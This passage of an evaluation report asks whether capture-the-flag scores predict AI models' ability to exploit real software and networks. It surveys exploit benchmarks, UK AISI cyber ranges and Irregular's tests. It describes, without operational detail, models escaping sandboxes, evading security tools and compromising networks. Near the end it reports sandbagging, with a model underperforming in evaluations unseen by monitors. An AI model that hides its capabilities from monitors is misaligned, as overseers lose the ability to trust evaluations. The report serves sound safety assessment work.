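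*ExploitBench* measures the distance between the two. It groups its 16 steps into five tiers, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). V8 runs website code inside a sandbox, a restricted area of memory that an attacker has to escape. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of three models took to each tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Tier | Steps | What the agent demonstrates | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
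|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 3 | It triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | It gains some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | It reads or changes memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | It takes control of what the program executes | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Mythos Preview scored 90% on triggering flaws but 44% at the benchmark's top tier, while Opus 4.7 scored 59% and zero. Triggering a flaw may look easier than it is, because some official fixes include a test that triggers it. GPT-5.5's only success at the top tier was partial, since it redirected the program but didn't run its own code. It got the same result on the same flaw when the researchers replaced their harness with OpenAI's Codex.

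These tasks are also hard for people. For each of the 41 flaws, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of about $204 each.

An exploit that reaches the top tier still isn't a finished attack. *ExploitBench* doesn't test whether it would work on a slightly different version of the browser, or whether security software would detect it. CyberGym measures even less of an attack, because it only tests whether the program crashes.

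### Early scores and current ones

In March 2025, an agent built for Cybench exploited one of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, even when given descriptions of the flaws and five attempts at each. Teams of agents with specialised tools exploited five. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on 34 of the tasks by February 2026, and Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter later listed GPT-5.5 at 93.1%. The 90% comes from the first version of the benchmark, whose grader accepted some attacks that hadn't worked, so the true rate was probably lower.

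CyberGym scores rose almost as fast. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 17.9% of the flaws, and GPT-5 triggered 22.0% with long reasoning and 7.7% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 74%. The research group Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and frontier models can crash more than 95% of the programs if a crash from any flaw counts.

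ExploitGym was harder. In the first runs, in May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws within two hours each, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and none of the other five models exploited more than 54. The two leaders captured 226 and 210 flags, but many of these came from exploiting a flaw other than the one assigned. Sometimes an agent abandoned its assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reasonably leave these flags out of the main score, which measures exploitation of the assigned flaws. The exploits are still real, like those that use an unplanned flaw in a CTF challenge.

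The researchers had switched off standard defences for those runs, such as the random placement of a program in memory. When they switched the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45, GPT-5.5's 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's 54 to three. The other four models had no successes left. Exploiting real flaws in a benchmark can therefore still be much easier than exploiting flaws in production software.

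Low scores on ExploitGym don't always mean a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, exploited 15, but Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged a flaw impossible to exploit. It spent an average of $3.40 per task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

In September 2026, OpenAI published these scores for its own models and Anthropic's. The last row shows scores on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws.

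| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | not reported | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | not reported | not reported |

Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym understates its success rate on exploitable flaws, because some of the benchmark's flaws can't give an attacker control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that about 60% to 70% of the flaws can, with defences off. If the true share is 65%, Astra exploited about 0.424 / 0.65 = 65% of the exploitable flaws. OpenAI used a slightly smaller version with 869 tasks and removed the time limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from May.

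### Why 100% became 39%

OpenAI suspected that familiarity with old flaws had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. A rebuilt version of the test contains 20 severe flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 61 points lower on this version, but familiarity may not explain the whole drop because the two tests differ in several other ways.

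The original and rebuilt versions are scored differently. On the original, a model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts, and otherwise gets credit for the steps it completed. Astra's 100% must mean that it ran its own code at least once for every flaw, since no other result earns full credit. (Epoch AI's ExploitBench charts use an average across attempts, which is lower for inconsistent models.) The rebuilt version reports how often the model ran its own code, with no credit for earlier steps.

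The new figure also appears to be an average over attempts. If it counted the flaws that a model exploited at least once, out of 20, it would be a multiple of 5%, which neither 39.0% nor 5.5% is. Suppose Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, and its attempts were independent. Its best-of-five score would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 92%.

The real figure would be lower, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as GPT-5 did on web challenges. But the change in scoring could explain a good part of the drop. The scoring change probably matters even more for Sol, whose 78.5% score may include many flaws for which it completed some steps but never ran its own code.

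The new tasks may also be harder. They include official releases of Chrome as well as V8 on its own, and the agent has to exploit the specified flaw, so recalling a different one shouldn't be enough. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. The limit of 300 turns also lowered Sol's score, which was 11.5% with looser limits. The sample of 20 flaws is small, too. If each flaw had produced one result, the margin of error around 39% would be about 21 points.

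OpenAI could narrow down the explanation by scoring the original 41 flaws with the same targets and limits as the new ones. If Astra still did far better on the old flaws, the remaining explanations would be familiarity and the difficulty of the flaws. Contamination doesn't always have a large effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues found no strong sign of it when they compared older and newer flaws in CyberGym in 2025. ExploitBench changes the program's memory layout between checks, so an agent can't rely on addresses copied from a published exploit. This prevented credit for 429 submissions with fixed addresses, but a model could still recall how a flaw works.

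Familiarity also helps in real attacks on outdated software, so the 100% may be a fair guide to how well Astra could attack an old version of V8. The lower score is a better guide to the risk in the weeks after a new flaw becomes public, when many users haven't yet installed the patch.

### Models tested on both kinds of benchmark

Checking whether CTF scores predict success on known flaws requires models that have been tested on both, and few published results allow a clean comparison. Each pair of models in the table was scored on the same CTF test. Two of these tests, AISI's hardest CTF tasks and Irregular's self-contained exploitation challenges, appeared earlier in this report. The Cybench results come from AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

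| CTF test | Model | CTF score | ExploitGym | ExploitBench flaws with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 41 of 41 |
| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 30.3% | not reported |
| AISI's hardest tasks | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 13.4% | 0 of 41 |
| AISI's hardest tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 17.5% | 18 of 41 |
| Cybench | Claude Mythos Preview | 100%, one attempt | 17.5% | 18 of 41 |
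| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 100%, 30 attempts | 1.7% | not reported |

The models ran with different harnesses and time limits. On ExploitGym, Astra and Sol had no time limit, while the other models had two hours. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the Claude models ran in Claude Code, and Mythos Preview had extra instructions. Differences within a pair are therefore more meaningful than differences between pairs, although even GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used different harnesses on ExploitGym.

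Astra beat Sol on both contrived challenges and real flaws. These are fairly different methods of testing, so the agreement is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.6 on both, if reaching 100% in one attempt counts as better than needing up to 30. No pair includes a model that scored clearly higher on CTFs but did worse on real flaws.

The size of the difference is much harder to predict. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly level on AISI's tasks, but on ExploitBench one ran its own code for 18 flaws and the other for none. Part of this gap may be due to differences between versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some published comparisons used an early version that was about as capable as GPT-5.5, and a later version was much stronger. Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. With enough attempts, it solved nearly all of Cybench's CTF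 tasks, but it exploited fewer than 2% of the real flaws in ExploitGym.

Known flaws also vary too much for one forecast to cover them all. GPT-5.5 scored 93.1% on CVE-Bench but 13.4% on ExploitGym. A developer who used a CTF score to predict a success rate would have to say which kind of software the prediction covered.

### When every score rises with general ability

Even if researchers did test many models on both kinds of benchmark and found a correlation of .90, it might mean only that newer models are better at almost everything. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. To find out whether the two are otherwise related, a researcher would compare children of the same age.

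A partial correlation does something similar for models. It estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general ability. If x is the CTF score, y the score on known flaws and z a measure of general ability, then

r(xy, holding z constant) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In this invented example, CTF scores correlate .92 with general ability, scores on known flaws correlate .93 with it, and the two correlate .90 with each other. Then

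(.90 − .92 × .93) / √((1 − .92²)(1 − .93²)) = .0444 / .1441 ≈ .31.

Without adjusting for general ability, CTF scores account for 81% of the variance in scores on known flaws. Among models of equal general ability, they account for only about 9%, so the CTF benchmark would provide little information that a developer couldn't get from a general test.

The partial correlation of .31 is sensitive to small changes in the correlations with general ability. If those were .88 and .90 instead, the partial correlation would be .52. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval around .31 would run from about −.36 to .77, and an estimate of .31 would need about 42 models to be statistically significant.

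Claims of correlation in this field sometimes rest on as few as two models. According to CyberGym's project website, scores on the benchmark correlate "strongly" with the ability to discover flaws in real software, based on a comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 did find more flaws, but two models with unequal scores always produce a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so the comparison can't show how strong the relationship is.

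Even when the partial correlation is low, a CTF score can still predict exploitation if general ability is what lets a model exploit software, because the score reflects general ability. A safety team that wants only a forecast may not care why the score predicts exploitation. The reason matters for a model trained specifically on CTF challenges, because its score may rise without any change in general ability.

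### Evidence that could separate the abilities

Discriminant evidence would show that CTF scores predict exploitation better than they predict other things, and better than other tests do. Researchers could look for it with Campbell and Fiske's design, measuring two abilities, exploiting memory errors and exploiting websites, each with both contest puzzles and known flaws. NYU CTF Bench has enough binary exploitation and web challenges for rough scores, and ExploitGym and CVE-Bench could supply the known flaws. If the puzzles measure specific abilities, binary exploitation scores should predict ExploitGym results better than web scores do, and the reverse should hold for CVE-Bench. If all four sets of scores correlated equally, general ability would be the simpler explanation.

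A combined benchmark score can't show whether CTF scores predict exploitation of known flaws in real software. Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks, including CTF challenges, known flaws and cyber ranges, into a single index of cyber ability. The index is useful for tracking progress, and it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But combining the benchmarks assumes that they measure one underlying ability. Discriminant evidence would test that assumption by showing whether they measure different abilities.

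Models that are similar in general ability but differ in exploitation are particularly informative about whether one follows from the other. In scores published by OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability, but Astra leads by 12 points on ExploitGym. Across those two models, Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5, ExploitGym scores have a correlation of −.35 with the index and +.34 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. With five models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the models are so close in general ability that any correlation would probably be weak. The results suggest that exploitation scores at the frontier don't simply follow general ability. They can't show whether CTF scores would predict exploitation better, because OpenAI's table has no CTF results for the Claude models.

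*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing different abilities side by side. It combines Jeopardy challenges, attack-and-defence contests, cyber ranges, multiple-choice tests of security knowledge and tests of handling private data. Models scored between 61% and 89% on the knowledge tests and between 10% and 46% on Cybench. The researchers conclude that a model that knows about security can't necessarily attack or defend.

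Knowledge and CTF skill may be separate, but the difference in average scores isn't evidence that they are. Pupils may average 90% on an easy spelling test and 30% on a hard essay, even if the same pupils come top in both. The researchers would need to show that models rank differently on knowledge tests than on CTF tasks.

Their results allow a small check of this kind. Across the four models with scores on both Cybench and all the knowledge tests, the correlation between Cybench scores and average knowledge scores is .09. This is some discriminant evidence, since CTF scores appear to measure more than the facts a model knows. But there are only four models, and the researchers' own company made two of them. The test is also easy to pass, because a multiple-choice exam and a CTF challenge differ in method as well as in subject. A low correlation between CTF challenges and another task that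 agents carry out with tools, such as repairing ordinary software, would be more convincing.

CAIBench provides even less evidence on whether challenge scores predict exploitation of known flaws. It has no counterpart to CVE-Bench or ExploitGym. The closest is a set of 27 robot-hacking challenges, several of which use published flaws in commercial robots. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report results on this set for only one model, their company's own alias1, which solved six, so the results can't show whether models that score higher on other challenges also do better on these.

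## Whether challenge scores predict attacks on unfamiliar software and whole networks

In tests that use known flaws, the tester chooses the program and describes the flaw. A real attacker may start with only a goal, such as reading a company's research files, and has to find both a flaw and a route to the target. Kane's extrapolation inference extends furthest when challenge scores are used to predict this kind of attack, and a few evaluators now test it. The most useful results come from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, because it ran the same models on contrived tasks and on real systems.

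### The same models on contrived and real targets

Among Irregular's tests, the Atomic Challenges are the most similar to CTF challenges. The 22 tasks each have a single goal and cover attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection by security tools. CyScenarioBench has about ten longer scenarios, in which an agent must plan an attack, carry it out in stages and recover when something fails.

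Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests agents on current, off-the-shelf products, including phones, routers and databases. The testers plant no flaw and suggest no route, so a task may have no solution. They give the agent a starting point and a goal, such as getting from a phone's web browser to its contacts. As in a CTF, a flag or similar hidden marker proves success.

The table shows Irregular's scores for two OpenAI models. The first four rows are average success rates over repeated attempts, and the rest are shares of challenges solved.

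| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

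An earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives different figures for Sol. There, it solved all 22 Atomic Challenges at least once but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%). Astra solved 20 of 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, so it might seem slightly worse than Sol at contrived tasks and far better at real ones.

However, Irregular may have changed some of the 22 tasks between the two reports or run them under different conditions. Sol's averages for the three kinds of Atomic task were all higher in the Sol report (98%, 91% and 56%) than in the Astra report, and the number of scenarios fell from 11 to 10. Both of Astra's failures must have been on evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% on the other two kinds, so they aren't evidence that it was worse at exploitation.

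FrontierCyber results from different dates aren't comparable either, because products receive updates and flaws become public. Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same version of the test at the same time. Sol's score rose from 10% to 15% between the reports, so comparing its earlier 19 of 197 with Astra's 86 of 226 would exaggerate the improvement.

### What the ceiling hid

Sol scored 85% on the exploitation tasks, so Astra could gain at most 15 points, which it did by scoring 100%. An even stronger model would score the same. On real systems, where there was far more room for improvement, the success rate rose two and a half times. A safety team that had seen only the exploitation scores would have known that Astra was better, but not that it could compromise so many more real products.

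Scores on the contrived tasks put the models in roughly the right order. In the Sol report, GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 92% and 91% on exploitation tasks, and Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger overall. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found. But the scores did not predict success rates on real systems, where a score of 85% on contrived exploitation tasks corresponded to a 15% success rate and a score of 100% corresponded to 38%.

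Evasion scores barely changed while success on real systems more than doubled, and a ceiling can't explain this because the evasion scores were only around 50%. The likely reason is that FrontierCyber doesn't yet penalise agents for setting off alarms, though Irregular describes such a penalty as a possible extension. Astra's gains may therefore be less useful against a monitored network.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on FrontierCyber, because some of its challenges may have no solution. Irregular also has to predict how difficult the challenges are before any model attempts them, and its predictions matched the results for Sol and Astra poorly. Sol did about as well on Hard challenges as on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

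Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but at most about 31 of the 226 challenges (14%) can be Elite. If there were more, Sol's overall score couldn't have reached 15%, given its scores in the other groups. Some FrontierCyber challenges use older versions of products with known flaws, so Astra's 86 successes don't amount to 86 zero-days.

### Why whole attacks fail more often than their parts

Sol did well on single tasks but succeeded in only 27% of its attempts at CyScenarioBench. Much of that gap could arise because a long attack gives an agent many chances to fail. An agent with an 85% chance of completing each of eight steps would complete all eight about 27% of the time.

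Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI began building cyber ranges partly because public CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI systems and poorly represented defensive monitoring. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

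Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing each step, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is p³²:

- 0.95³² ≈ 19%
- 0.99³² ≈ 72%

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 95% to 99% almost quadruples its overall success rate. Most CTF benchmarks are too small to detect such a gain. A tester would need to give each agent about 280 challenges to have an 80% chance of telling a 95% agent from a 99% agent.

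In practice, one failure rarely ends an attack. If the agent has two independent tries at each step, its chance of completing a step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 19% to 92%. The agent may also find a way around a step it can't complete. Recovery from mistakes can therefore matter more than reliability at each step, and a short challenge tests recovery much less.

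Retries don't always help, though. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time, and some mistakes, such as alerting the staff, are hard to undo. AISI's results suggest that hard steps stop many runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and none of its ten runs reached the end. If it had been equally reliable at every step, that average would imply about 95% reliability per step, and about 21% of runs would be expected to finish. Even then, all ten runs would fall short about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

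### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks and was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure therefore shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

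A newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The table combines these results with later ones. The CTF scores come from gentic.news's report on AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5, in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

| Model | Expert CTF tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | not reported | not reported |
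| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | not solved | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 or 3 of 10 (accounts differ) | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | best result when tested | not reported | not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | not reported | not reported | 11 of 11 |
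| GPT-6.2 Astra | not reported | not reported | not reported | 12 of 12 |

CTF scores and results on The Last Ones agree fairly well for the first three models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close on both, and GPT-5.4 was behind on both. But three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so The Last Ones could easily have missed a large difference between the two leaders.

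Single-task scores overstated how well open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could carry out a whole attack compared with closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it stalled earlier and only matched the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from the number of completed steps whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

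Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It is much harder than The Last Ones, which has weak defences and a planted attack route. Zero Energy's designers planted no such route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems and received no login details or instructions on how to do it.

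Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, though an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Sol failed every time, even though The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time, tokens or different instructions might have helped Sol. Still, Sol's top result on one simulated company network didn't predict success on the next.

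Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. But scores went straight from zero to the maximum, so the range shows that the Astra models are better than Sol but not by how much. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with its predecessor.

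The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges. A solver can pass many CTF challenges by recognising a familiar type of flaw, but these models had to do original research. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

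### What the ranges still leave out

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on Zero Energy under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. AISI also switched off the safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with these models.

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no people or AI systems responding to attacks. A company with staff watching for alarms might have stopped the models. The models also didn't have to remain in the network unnoticed or cause any damage.

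Several other features made the test easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, so AISI treats the result as that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

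The network's small size could have helped the models by giving them fewer places to search, or hindered them because it lacked cloud services, real users and neglected old systems, all of which can give attackers a way in. The models also had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling," because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is fair for Zero Energy, but the models could do worse on a network with active defenders.

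### Choosing what to attack

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose targets by putting 40 vulnerable web services into one environment. The agent had to find the services, identify them, and divide its effort among them. Gemini 3 Pro captured 11 correct flags, and the other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each captured between five and eight.

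Gemini, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each investigated all 40 services within their budgets, but even Gemini exploited barely a quarter of them. Four of the six models also submitted wrong flags.

Agents also spent most of their effort on failures. In one set of runs, the harness assigned new agents to a service until they solved it or gave up. With the smallest budget per agent, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.2 agents on each service it solved and 8.1 on each one it didn't. Deciding when to stop is part of an attacker's skill, and a benchmark that presents one target at a time barely measures it.

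The test has weaknesses as a measure of target selection. All 40 services came from CTF collections and contained a flaw, so an agent never had to recognise that a service wasn't worth attacking. The harness also sent agents to each service it discovered, which removed much of the model's choice. Rani and colleagues didn't give the models the same 40 challenges one at a time, so the low scores could reflect hard challenges or small budgets rather than poor choices. GPT-5.2's solve rate is 17.5% in the main results but 55% to 62.5% under other settings in an appendix, so the two figures probably count success differently.

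Two further cases involved services that the agent could reach only after breaking into a public one. The two cases contained five flags in total, and no model captured more than two. All six models made some progress on the public services but rarely exploited the hidden ones. These models were already several generations old by December 2026, and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggests that newer models are much better at this.

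### Flaws that nobody had reported

AI systems have also found zero-days in production software. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a remotely exploitable one in the Linux kernel in May 2025. Around the same time, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find 15 zero-days in open-source projects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

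By 2026, models were also turning such flaws into working exploits. Sol found a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let someone with read-only access take over the database server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit it. In another test, Astra found a memory error in a widely used database and exploited it to run its own code. It did the same with a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it.

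In another test, Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. The sandbox's developers had published a fix to its source code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol noticed the fix, worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and completed an exploit five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that included the fix. The developers already knew of the flaw, so it wasn't strictly a zero-day.

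Models can also find longer attacks on real systems. AISI reports that a frontier model found a five-step route through a real cloud system that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Nobody had planted the route. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

These finds show that models can attack unfamiliar production software, but not how often they succeed. Most accounts list the flaws but not how many programs the model searched or how much help people gave it. Irregular adds that a flaw found in source code may be useless to an attacker if the installed product never runs that code. FrontierCyber avoids this problem by counting failures and requiring the agent to reach a specific goal.

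The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen regards the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as the first complete attack by a model outside a laboratory. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. An agent can reuse exposed credentials without being able to solve a hard CTF challenge.

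### When scores were too high and when they were too low

Booz Allen's tests include a clear case of a contrived task overstating ability. It tested 18 models on finding flaws in compiled software and on breaking into a company network with active defences. Every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models that attempted a real, previously unseen flaw in a large production library scored zero, including one that examined the right component and concluded that it was safe.

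This was a single flaw, and the nine zeros are hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's own statement that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw and that Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web reads the zeros as scores rather than proof that every attempt failed, and notes that Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in May 2026.

The same tests also show how a score can understate a model's ability. Each model had an attacker's computer but no harness to supply tools or keep it on task. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, while Mythos came first with 80. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models on their own "materially understates" the risk. The firm has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, but the GPT-4o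 results on InterCode-CTF also showed how much a harness can affect a score.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) makes a similar case with production software. It reports new zero-days found with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, using a custom harness for vulnerability research. A developer who looked only at Opus 4.6's score of under 2% on ExploitGym could have missed that the model can find zero-days.

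The best early scores on CyberGym were about 20%, yet Wang and colleagues report that the project led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches.

Whether a CTF score overstates or understates an agent's chance of success therefore depends partly on what a safety team wants to predict. A high score tends to overstate the agent's chance against one particular system, especially a well-defended one, while a low or middling score can understate its chance of finding a vulnerable system among many. In the comparison with Astra, Sol failed 85% of the FrontierCyber challenges but reached its goal in 34. A company worried about its own network would care mostly about the failures, but a government worried about criminals who can choose their victims would care more about the successes.

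## What decisions the scores can support

The last of Kane's four inferences goes from an agent's ability to an action, such as delaying a release. A score can justify one action and not another. If a smoke alarm never misses a fire but also goes off whenever someone burns toast, its silence is good evidence that there is no fire, but the alarm going off is poor evidence that there is one. Messick's consequential aspect adds the question of who suffers when the test is wrong. A safety team has to answer that question even though theorists disagree about whether it belongs to validity.

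### Four uses and their assumptions

Developers and governments use CTF scores in four main ways, each with its own assumption.

| Use | Example of a decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Release a low-scoring model without extra safeguards | Any agent able to attack production software would also score high, and the tester ran this one at full strength |
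| Declaring a dangerous ability present | Restrict a high-scoring model | An agent can't score high unless it can attack production software |
| Ranking models | Put the strictest safeguards on the top scorer | Models come in the same order on challenges and on production software |
| Tracking change over time | Warn that the danger is growing faster | Test conditions stay the same, and a higher score means more real ability |

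An invented example shows how one test can suit the first use and not the second. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Dangerous models score high 90% of the time, and harmless ones 50% of the time. If p is the initial probability of danger, h the chance that a dangerous model scores high and g the chance that a harmless one does, then

probability of danger after a high score = ph / (ph + (1 − p)g) = .18 / .58 ≈ 31%,

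probability of danger after a low score = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − g)) = .02 / .42 ≈ 5%.

A low score makes danger much less likely, but a high-scoring model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used test results to sort 18 models into zones for each kind of risk. Green models are suitable for routine deployment, yellow ones need stronger safeguards, and red ones require a halt to development or deployment. For cyber offence, the lab used CTF challenges and a test of whether a model could analyse a vulnerability and build a working exploit. It concluded that no model had reached the yellow zone.

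One of the 18 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had helped researchers at Berkeley find 15 zero-days. This is evidence against taking a green rating to mean that a model is of little use against real software. It doesn't refute the lab's conclusion, because finding a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it.

Inferring from a low capture-the-flag score that a model lacks a dangerous ability is most plausible when the score is very low and the ability is very advanced. A model that can't solve school-level puzzles, even with a good harness and many attempts, almost certainly can't write exploits for a modern browser. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't carry out crude attacks, such as reusing exposed passwords, because it might manage those while failing hard puzzles.

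Testing a model at its full ability is also difficult, as GPT-4o's early runs on InterCode-CTF showed. If a poor harness in the invented example meant that only 50% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones scored high, a low score would reduce the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 15%.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. A low score from a model like Astra would therefore be less reassuring than the same score from a 2023 model. The finding isn't evidence that Astra holds back in ordinary tests, because OpenAI had deliberately pushed the model to evade the monitors.

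Frontier models no longer score low on most CTF suites, so testers can't use those suites to rule out exploitation ability in these models. The scores can still help rule it out in smaller models, if testers make a serious effort to get the best performance from each one.

### Declaring an ability present

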